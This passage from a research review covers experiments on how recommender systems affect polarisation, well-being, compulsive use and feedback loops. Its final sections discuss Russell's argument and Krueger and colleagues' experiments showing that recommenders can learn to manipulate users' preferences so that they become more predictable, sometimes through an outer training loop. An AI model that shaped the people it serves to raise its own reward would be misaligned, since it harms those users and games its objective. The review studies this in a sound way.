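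The researchers recruited American users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the treatment began.

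After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, it added hostile posts, so people saw 23% more of them. The 1,256 people who completed the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
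|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the effects run in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause the change, and because questions placed inside the feed gave similar results. Most participants didn't notice any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

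Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties, but it was only about two points on a 100-point scale when measured the day after the experiment ended. Participants also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

Piccardi and colleagues found a change in affective polarisation, while Gauthier and colleagues found none from X's ordinary feeds. This may be because Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all the hostile posts, which reduced hostility much more than switching feeds would.

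A longer experiment suggests that such effects can last as long as the new ranking stays in place. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings, mostly designed to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side didn't change.

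### Slanted video recommendations

To find out whether recommendations can radicalise viewers, Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were evenly split.

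The slanted suggestions changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole claim by assigning people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed the same, and it also found no substantial effect. The first video did influence the opinions of moderates, so the lack of effect wasn't because the videos couldn't persuade anyone.

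The researchers made their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, so the null result isn't just a consequence of YouTube's reforms in 2019. But a session of 15 to 30 minutes can't show what happens to someone who watches slanted videos every evening for years. Liu and colleagues also note that they can't rule out effects on a small number of vulnerable people. Radicalising even one viewer in ten thousand would be serious on a site with two billion users, but it wouldn't show up in an average over a few thousand participants.

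### Why some experiments find effects and others don't

The table compares the experiments on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues' study appears twice because turning ranking on and turning it off were separate tests.

| Experiment | Platform and date | Participants | Length of treatment | Change tested | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | – | 3 months | Ranking off | None detected |
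| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | about 1,200 | 7 weeks | Ranking on | Policy views 0.12 SD to the right |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | about 3,760 | 7 weeks | Ranking off | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 1,256 | 1 week | Fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 points warmer or cooler towards the other party |
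| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | 9,386 | 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Polarisation down 0.03 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube | 8,883 | One session | Slanted or increasingly extreme videos | None detected |

(SD stands for standard deviation. A dash means that the summary of the experiment gives no figure.)

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in precision. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations, but they would have missed an effect as small as the 0.03 that Stray and colleagues measured. Their failure to detect an effect is therefore compatible with a small one, but not with the idea that Facebook's feed was rapidly turning its users into extremists, at least in the autumn of 2020.

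The participants weren't typical users either. CSMaP reports that people in the ranked group of the chronological-feed experiment spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American monthly user. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Effects are probably smaller on someone who rarely opens X and doesn't use it for politics. On the other hand, Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, so their participants still saw the usual ranking on their phones, which would reduce the measured effect.

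All the experiments that measured attitudes on real platforms took place in the United States, mostly around an election, when people see more politics but many have already made up their minds. Gauthier and colleagues measured a shift to the right on X in 2023, but X has since replaced its recommender, so the shift may be larger, smaller or absent today. I put less weight on the direction in which opinions moved than on their finding that turning ranking on can have different effects from turning it off.

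Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argued that public debate exaggerates how much algorithms expose people to false content and how much social media causes polarisation. The experiments published since then found effects too small to overturn this view, but they make it hard to maintain that ranking has no political effect.

An experiment on a few thousand users, like a small A/B test, can't show how people who write posts respond to a ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these writers learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the supply of posts available to everyone. The treatment and control groups both draw on that supply, so comparing them can't measure how ranking has changed it.

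## Do recommenders waste users' time or harm their well-being?

A Netflix subscriber in the United States can choose from about 7,000 titles, so any account of the harm recommenders do should start with how well they help people choose.

### What good recommendations are worth

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated how much engagement Netflix would lose if it used a simpler recommender. They fitted a model of viewers' choices to data on two million subscribers, and checked it against an experiment that randomly made some categories of title more or less prominent. According to the model, engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix showed everybody the same popular titles, and by 4% if it went back to the method it used ten years earlier.

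Merely showing people a title explains little of why they watch what Netflix recommends. The researchers compared how likely people are to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average person is to watch it without a recommendation. The effect that showing the title would have on anyone accounted for 6.8% of the gap. About half came from Netflix picking people who were more likely to watch the title anyway, and the remaining 41.9% from recommendations having more effect on the people Netflix picked. But these figures measure only engagement, and the researchers decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users.

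*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to measuring that, with a holdout experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. The second group watched for 0.37% longer, gave 0.57% more thumbs up, and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter).

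The average title they played was no better liked, so the improvements mostly helped people find something to watch more often. For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.37% is about 27 seconds. Netflix doesn't observe what the person would otherwise have done with those seconds, so it can't tell whether they are a gain. The researchers all worked for Netflix.

Shops provide better evidence, because a customer who returns a sofa has had time to judge it. Between January 2020 and December 2021, the furniture retailer Wayfair showed some of 9 million shoppers bestsellers instead of personalised rankings. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, found that shoppers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy from the same category again. The researchers also simulated limiting Wayfair to the last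 seven days of each shopper's browsing history. This made the recommendations worse, and the estimated benefit to a shopper fell from $25 to $18.

Personalisation doesn't always save people effort. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* reports another retail experiment, in which shoppers with personalised rankings searched more than those who saw bestsellers, and also bought more. The algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit, but shoppers were still considerably better off.

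These results don't carry over easily to social media. A shop has a reason to avoid bad matches because shoppers pay for each product and can return it. Social media users don't pay for the posts they see and can't return them, so the platform lacks this incentive.

### Paying people to leave

In 2020, Hunt Allcott and three other economists published the largest early experiment that paid people to leave a social media platform. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), 580 people deactivated Facebook for four weeks, and 1,081 others served as controls. Those who left spent more time offline, including with friends and family, and felt better. They also used Facebook less afterwards. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the improvement in well-being at 0.09 standard deviations.

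*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which found smaller effects. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election, and was part of the collaboration with Meta described earlier. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

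Leaving Facebook improved the combined index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. If the index follows a bell curve, these effects would move the median user to the 52.4th and 51.6th percentiles, respectively. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result is less certain, because its P value rises from 0.016 to 0.14 after a correction for the 61 outcomes the project tested.

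The effects are about 22% and 15% as large as that of an average psychological treatment, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. That seems a fair amount for something free, but far less than one would expect from public debate about social media.

The participants weren't typical, because they had all said they would leave Facebook for $25 a week. Of the 673,388 people who clicked on the Facebook invitation, only 43,249 accepted that price, agreed to take part and completed the first survey. People who get a lot out of Facebook would presumably have asked for more, so the average user might gain less from leaving, or even be worse off.

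Even these participants wanted to be paid to give up Facebook, although it was making them slightly less happy. Perhaps they get things from it that questions about mood don't capture, such as news of a cousin's baby. They may also have trouble controlling their use, or stay because everyone else does. Other experiments have investigated the last two explanations.

### Why leaving a platform doesn't test its ranking

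People who deactivate Facebook lose the ranked feed, but also notifications, groups and other people's photos, and any of these losses could explain a change in their mood. To isolate the effect of ranking, an experiment has to keep people on the platform and change only the order of posts. Gauthier and colleagues did this on X and found no overall effect on well-being.

Evidence from Facebook's early years suggests that social media can harm users' mental health even without a ranked feed. Facebook spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005, so researchers could compare students who already had it with students who didn't yet. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed at the time.

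Deactivation doesn't take people away from recommenders either. In phone data from the 2025 study, leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and moved all of that time to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The Instagram result therefore mostly compares one set of feeds with another, and provides little evidence on whether people would be happier with no feeds or with better ones.

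### Separating habit from self-control

Suppose someone spends two and a half hours a day on social media. They might enjoy all of it, or they might have planned to spend an hour and a half and failed to stop, which would mean they have a self-control problem. Either way, using it today may make them want it more tomorrow, which economists call habit.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song designed an experiment to tell these apart. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and tested two treatments.

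To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Over the three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that habit matters, because without it their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

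To measure self-control problems, one experiment gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. The tool was optional, and someone who always does what they planned would have no reason to use it, but 89% set limits. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests they expected to choose badly without it.

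The researchers then used these results to estimate a model of how people decide how much to use the apps. They concluded that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is larger than the effect of the limits, partly because people underestimate their future use and so don't fully protect themselves. Habit alone doesn't count as harm in the model, since a habit can be good for someone.

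The effect varied widely among participants. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The researchers estimate that an extra 48 minutes a day costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Those minutes add up to nearly 17 hours over the three weeks, so the loss is only about 27 cents per hour of overuse. It is so low because the first minutes beyond what someone planned are almost worth having, and only the last ones are clearly a waste. By comparison, estimates of the total benefit Americans get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

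The effects on well-being were also modest. Paying people to cut down raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety weren't statistically significant. The limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

The 31% figure is often cited in arguments about feeds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recommenders. It includes time in web browsers, and people can lose an evening to a group chat as easily as to ranked videos. It also dates from 2020, before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms, so the share may well be higher now. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, so a tool that people have to find in their phone's settings would probably achieve much less.

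### Products people use but wish did not exist

A student with perfect self-control may still be worse off because TikTok exists. If everyone at college talks about what they saw on TikTok, a student who stays off it is left out. So the student joins, but would prefer that nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they tested for it with more than 1,000 American college students.

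The researchers asked each student to put a price on giving up a platform for four weeks. Students might have to act on their answers, so they had a reason to be honest. The researchers asked about leaving by oneself, leaving while other participating students were also asked to leave, and a deactivation that covered all participating students on the campus. The table shows the average answers from students who used the platform.

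| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | needs to be paid $55 | needs to be paid $47 |
| Leaving while others are also asked to leave | needs to be paid $39 | needs to be paid $37 |
| Everybody leaves together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Students who didn't use a platform were even keener to get rid of it. Of the non-users, 83% would have paid something to remove TikTok from their campus, and 56% to remove Instagram.

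The users' answers show how much the payment people would accept to leave a platform can overstate its value. The average user would pay $24 to remove TikTok for everyone, so using it while others do is worth −$24 to them compared with a campus without it. They would need $55 to leave alone, so staying off TikTok while others use it must be worth $55 less, or −$79. The $55 measures how much better it is to be on TikTok than to be left out, and both are worse than a campus without it.

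Economists usually estimate a platform's total benefit by multiplying the first kind of payment by the number of users, as *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) does for four platforms. For a million students like these, that method would put TikTok's value at $55 million for four weeks, whereas asking about TikTok's existence gives a loss of $24 million.

Habit is another reason such estimates may be too high. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* multiplies its monthly figure by 12 to get a yearly one, but says this may be an overestimate. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, people who had been paid to leave for a month put a lower value on later months of access.

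The evidence for the trap has weaknesses. Students on one campus have unusually close social ties, so the trap may be weaker for older adults whose friends live in different cities. The answers also aren't fully consistent. About 60% of TikTok's users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Many students may like the idea of a month off together without wanting TikTok gone permanently. For Instagram, the two figures were closer, at 46% and 57%. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app, so the answers don't just reflect a general dislike of technology.

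The trap comes from other people's use, so it could exist even on a platform with a purely chronological feed. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok stayed mainly because they feared missing out. A recommender could make this fear worse, for instance by showing people posts about parties they weren't invited to, but the experiment didn't test that.

### The dispute over adolescents

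Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2023 that social media is a major cause of what he calls an epidemic of mental illness among teenage girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers disputed this kind of explanation in *Nature* in 2024, partly because young people who are already struggling may use social media more.

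The Instagram deactivation study is the best experimental evidence for Haidt's account. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the effect for any other group. The result also fits the finding that students' mental health worsened when Facebook reached their colleges.

Experiments on individuals may also understate the harm. A girl who leaves Instagram by herself still goes to school with friends who are on it, and may feel left out. If the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe also affects teenagers, she might gain much more from everyone leaving. Some studies have found that restricting phones at school, which affects all pupils at once, improves their well-being or academic results. But these restrictions remove games, messages and distraction in class as well as feeds.

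In Odgers's favour, the finding about young women came from an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance. The differences between the four groups (by age and sex) weren't quite statistically significant, with a P value of 0.062. And the effect of leaving Instagram on everyone aged 18 to 24 was only about 17% of the rise in distress since 2008. The researchers stress that this comparison doesn't show how much of the rise Instagram caused, because spending five extra weeks away from one app is very different from growing up with it.

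Most of the other evidence is correlational, including 226 studies covered by a 2022 meta-analysis. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own data and compared the results with those from the experiment. The correlational estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This undermines studies that find a weak link as much as those that find a strong one.

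The deactivation, self-control and campus experiments included only adults. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song think self-control problems may be larger among adolescents, who may form habits more easily and be less aware of the problem. But they add that young people may also benefit more, particularly those with nobody like themselves nearby, and that it is unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use.

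The evidence that Instagram slightly worsens the mood of many young women is reasonably good. The claim that recommenders caused the decline in teenagers' mental health needs much more support, starting with experiments on teenagers.

### Is it addiction?

Some of the disagreement arises because economists and psychiatrists define "addiction" differently. Economists use it to mean habit combined with self-control problems. By that definition, the 2020 experiment shows that many people are somewhat addicted to social media, as the researchers say.

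The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, doesn't list social media addiction. It does list gambling disorder, in which people struggle to control their gambling and continue despite harm. This is the strongest argument for using the word "addiction" about social media, because it shows that people can become addicted without taking a drug. Social media, like gambling, is available at all hours and constantly refined through A/B tests.

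The argument against treating heavy phone use as an addiction is that the usual signs are too common to identify people who are ill. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of "moderate" addiction, such as checking their phone as soon as they woke up, and 41% had at least one sign of "severe" addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. Yet only 19% felt that their phone made their life worse.

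*Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) used a narrower definition of problematic use, which requires both a lack of control and real damage to someone's life. It found that people with problematic use received 27.4% more notifications than others and responded to a larger share of them. This is only a correlation, and heavy users naturally receive more notifications, but notifications may deserve attention as well as ranking.

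The word "addiction" matters outside psychology too, now that a jury has found Meta and Google liable in a case about allegedly addictive design. There is good evidence that many people use social media for longer than they would choose in advance, but not that most users have an addiction like gambling disorder, although some people's use may be that severe.

### Changing the design itself

The most direct way to test whether a feed wastes people's time is to change one feature and leave the rest unchanged. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) did this with autoplay, which starts the next episode after a five-second countdown. According to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, the participants were 76 people who already watched at least a moderate amount of Netflix, and half of them turned autoplay off.

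Those who turned autoplay off watched for 21 fewer minutes a day, and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. They took on average 24 seconds longer between episodes. That short pause seems to have been enough for some people to notice that they would rather go to bed. The study had so few participants that the true effect could be much larger or smaller. Shorter sessions also don't prove that people were better off.

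Experiments like this are hard to find, especially ones that also measure well-being. The Wayfair trial turned personalisation off, but on a shopping site. The experiments that replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones were mostly about politics. A good trial of infinite scroll would give some users of a large platform a feed that stops after 30 posts unless they ask for more, and track their sleep and mood for several months. A platform could easily run this trial, but outsiders would have to rely on browser extensions, which don't work in the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling.

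Deactivation is also a poor substitute because few people want to give up a platform entirely. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* notes that many want to spend less time scrolling the news feed but just as much time posting in their university's groups.

Even a trial that found large effects on time spent would not show which features are bad for people, since autoplay and a better script both keep viewers watching. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest asking what people would choose in advance. In their sense, a feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would rather not have it tomorrow, and merely engaging if they would be happy to keep it. Researchers could test this by asking people on Sunday whether they want autoplay for the coming week, and how much they would pay to get the option they chose.

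## What happens when a recommender learns from behaviour it has shaped?

After a recommender launches, the platform keeps retraining it on what its users do. What they do depends partly on what the recommender showed them, so retraining creates a feedback loop.

### How the loop works

One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The recommender predicts how a viewer would respond to each candidate item and shows the ones with the highest scores.
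2. The viewer watches some items and skips others, and the platform records both.
3. The platform retrains the model on the new records.
4. The retrained model chooses the next items.

The records contain no responses to items that the recommender left out. If the model underrates a video, viewers don't see it, so the model gets no evidence that it was wrong.

Suppose two new cookery videos, A and B, are equally good, and half of all viewers would finish either one. The recommender shows each viewer only the video with the higher estimated completion rate. It starts by guessing that 40% of viewers will finish each video, and gives this guess as much weight as a record of ten viewers, four of whom finished. It happens to show A first. Ten people see A and five finish it, so the estimate for A becomes (4 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 45%. The estimate for B is still 40%, so the next viewers get A as well.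 After 100 viewers, the estimate for A is (4 + 50)/(10 + 100), or about 49%, and nobody has seen B.

The outcome is different if the starting guess is too high. With a guess of 60%, the estimate for A falls to (6 + 5)/20 = 55% after ten viewers, and the recommender shows B. The recommender therefore corrects its overestimates through normal use, but an underestimate can last indefinitely. The usual remedy is exploration, or deliberately showing some items that the model doesn't rate highly. X does this by reserving room for posts that few people have seen.

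The loop can narrow what people see even if they have no preferences. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated it in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, using eight recommendation algorithms and four sets of real ratings of films, music and products. In each round, every simulated user picked one item at random from a list of 30, and the researchers then retrained the algorithms with the new choices included. Some algorithms came to recommend popular items more and more, and their recommendations became less varied. Since users picked at random from their lists, the algorithms must have caused the trend by deciding what went on them. Re-ranking the lists to favour less popular items could counteract this, and with suitable settings the benefit lasted.

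### The campaign that told people to go to bed

The best field evidence on the loop comes from a campaign that seems to have backfired. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video platforms, whose users spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

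From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted these reminder videos to a random 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant to the videos' ranking scores, which made them more likely, but not certain, to appear in the feed. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest.

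During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came from the people who got a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

The extra use continued after the campaign, as the table shows. (It is based on weekly totals, so the first row differs slightly from the daily averages above.)

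| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +4.9% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | None detected |

The lasting rise in late-night use is well established. The evidence for a lasting change in total use is weaker, because each estimate after the campaign week is only about two standard errors from zero.

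The reminders may have worked on a few people. Among those who hadn't used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this could be due to chance.

### Did the recommender learn, or did people just like the videos?

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to "forced exploration". They think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and related material. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. When the campaign showed them one, they responded well, and the recommender changed what it showed them from then on.

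Their mathematical model explains why ordinary use wouldn't have corrected the mistake. After new evidence comes in, the recommender's estimate of how much celebrity content a user wants becomes

new estimate = old estimate + ω × (true value − old estimate)

Here ω is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the new evidence is more informative relative to the old. The model also includes a penalty for changing the feed, so the recommender changes it only if the estimate has moved far enough.

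Suppose celebrity videos would ideally make up 6% of someone's feed, the recommender's estimate is 2%, and it ignores changes of less than one percentage point. If ordinary use gives ω = 0.1, the estimate rises by only 0.4 points and the feed stays the same. If the campaign gives ω = 0.5, the estimate rises by 2 points and celebrity videos go up to 4% of the feed. They stay at 4% after the campaign ends because the recommender keeps its new estimate.

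Another possible explanation is that people simply liked the videos. A friendly message from a famous actor may have worked as an advertisement for celebrity content or for the whole app. Luo and colleagues used several tests to distinguish between the two explanations.

They first looked at what the platform recommended in 38 categories. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had seen a lot of before the experiment. Games, anime and sports gained, while books, cars and news lost. This is what one would expect if the recommender had revised its estimate of these users' tastes.

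People watched a larger share of the videos the platform recommended in almost every category, and the increase had no clear relation to celebrity content. If the reminders had advertised celebrity content, people should have become keener on videos similar to it. Luo and colleagues think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category.

The reminders didn't change how much people watched live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't select. This counts against the idea that the reminders made people fonder of the app in general, although Luo and colleagues say they can't rule this out entirely.

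A further test gave weaker support. The recommender should have learned most about people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, since it had some evidence of their interest but not much. The estimated increases were largest for these people, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues also argue that the reminder was too small a part of the feed to work as advertising, since it was at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user gets in a day. But this also counts against their own explanation, because one video gives a recommender very little to learn from.

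The pattern across categories is puzzling too. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations that went to games rose by 3.9%, while the share for celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. If the recommender had mainly detected an interest in celebrities, the celebrity share should have risen more. Perhaps the reminders got people to stay up for some other reason, and the recommender then adapted to what they watch at night. That would also be a feedback loop, but it would start with a change in the users rather than a taste they already had.

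Forced exploration seems the more likely explanation for the lasting changes in the feed, since something must have changed what the recommender showed people after the boost ended. It explains less convincingly why late-night use rose so much in the first week. The platform could test this explanation by rerunning the campaign and leaving some users' responses to the reminders out of the training data.

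Either way, an ordinary evaluation would have missed much of the effect, because most of the later extra use came after the campaign ended. The researchers didn't measure how people slept or felt, so we don't know whether better recommendations made up for the lost sleep.

### What happened at Spotify when recommendations couldn't learn

An older experiment is a useful comparison because its recommendations stayed fixed. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try". For some, a model chose the podcasts based on the music they had listened to. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, sex and country.

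In one study, personalised recommendations raised the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9% but made each person's listening less varied. Variety here means entropy, which is zero if all of someone's listening is in one category, such as true crime, and highest if it is spread evenly over all categories. People's listening also became less similar to that of other people.

The effects faded quickly once the experiment ended, so two weeks of personalised suggestions don't seem to have changed people's tastes for long. Spotify chose the podcasts in advance and didn't update them, whereas the Chinese platform's recommender could learn from each response. This may be why the sleep campaign's effects lasted longer. But the two experiments also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

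Personalisation doesn't always affect variety in the way Holtz and colleagues found. They cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher, but made people's choices more alike overall. Later simulations by Holzleitner and colleagues suggest that the choice of algorithm is one reason results differ, since different algorithms had different effects on variety even with the same data.

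### Creators are part of the loop

The people who make posts and videos also respond to the recommender. In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) analysed an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter ranked some users' tweets higher, which brought those users more likes, replies and retweets.

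Each extra response led the average user to spend about 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. For the most responsive 1% of users, the increase was more than 2.12 minutes. Users who got more responses also wrote more tweets and responded more to other people's, so a change in one person's reach can affect many others.

Creators also respond to the competition they see. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment on another large video platform. In January 2021, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to some users for eight days. These users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos of their own. The researchers suggest that a feed full of popular creators discourages amateurs from taking part.

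Both experiments measured how much people posted, and neither shows whether they changed what they posted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes such a change among American politicians, who became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A recommender trained on those posts then learns from material that its own earlier choices encouraged. Some people deliberately try to manipulate the ranking, but most creators in this loop just do more of what worked last time.

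### Can a recommender learn to make people more predictable?

In Luo and colleagues' explanation, the recommender discovers tastes that people already have. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the bolder claim that recommenders learn to change people's tastes. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his argument from *Human Compatible* that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making users more extreme would help the algorithm get more clicks.

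Whether this is right depends on how far ahead the objective looks. The general form is

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now (say, 1 for a click and 0 otherwise), r₁ is the reward at the next visit, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later visits count. One-step prediction sets γ to 0, so only the present click matters. Long-horizon optimisation uses a γ close to 1.

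Suppose a reader clicks on ordinary news stories half the time. A conspiracy story has a 30% chance of a click, but a reader who has seen it becomes absorbed in the subject and clicks on 60% of later recommendations. A one-step recommender shows the ordinary story, because 50% is more than 30%. Over ten visits with γ = 1, ordinary stories bring 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks, while starting with the conspiracy story brings 0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7. A long-horizon recommender that has learned this effect will show the conspiracy story, which leads to more total clicks from the fourth visit onwards.

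X's published value model is one-step, since it scores each post by what the viewer is likely to do with that post. It can still change people, but its formula includes no reward for making them easier to please later. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell described a different kind of system that learns to maximise clicks over the long term.

Such systems exist. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which sequences lead to the highest total reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites work on it from YouTube and Meta. But *PrefRec* (2022), which proposes a new method of this kind, describes long-term engagement as difficult to improve, partly because engineers struggle to design a suitable reward.

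### When one-step training isn't enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that limiting a recommender's objective to the next click can fail to prevent manipulation. A recommender can become more accurate either by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. One-step training normally keeps it from learning to change its users, but other parts of the training process can reintroduce that incentive.

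A simple game demonstrates this. In each round, the learner can give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. If its objective counts only the current round, it should never make this trade, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did.

The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners often gave up immediate reward for later reward. Those that happened to do so scored higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them, even though each learner's own objective still ignored future reward. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sometimes made the same choice without an outer loop, although the researchers had set γ to 0.

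Krueger and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated news recommender. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests shift faster and further. The researchers had programmed the simulated readers to become more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop increased a shift that was certain to happen.

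Companies run something like an outer loop when they keep whichever version of a feed wins an A/B test. A test of a week or two gives people little time to change. A test that runs for months is better at revealing harm, but a company that judges it by engagement alone could also select a version that wins by changing its users.

### What simulations show and what anyone has observed

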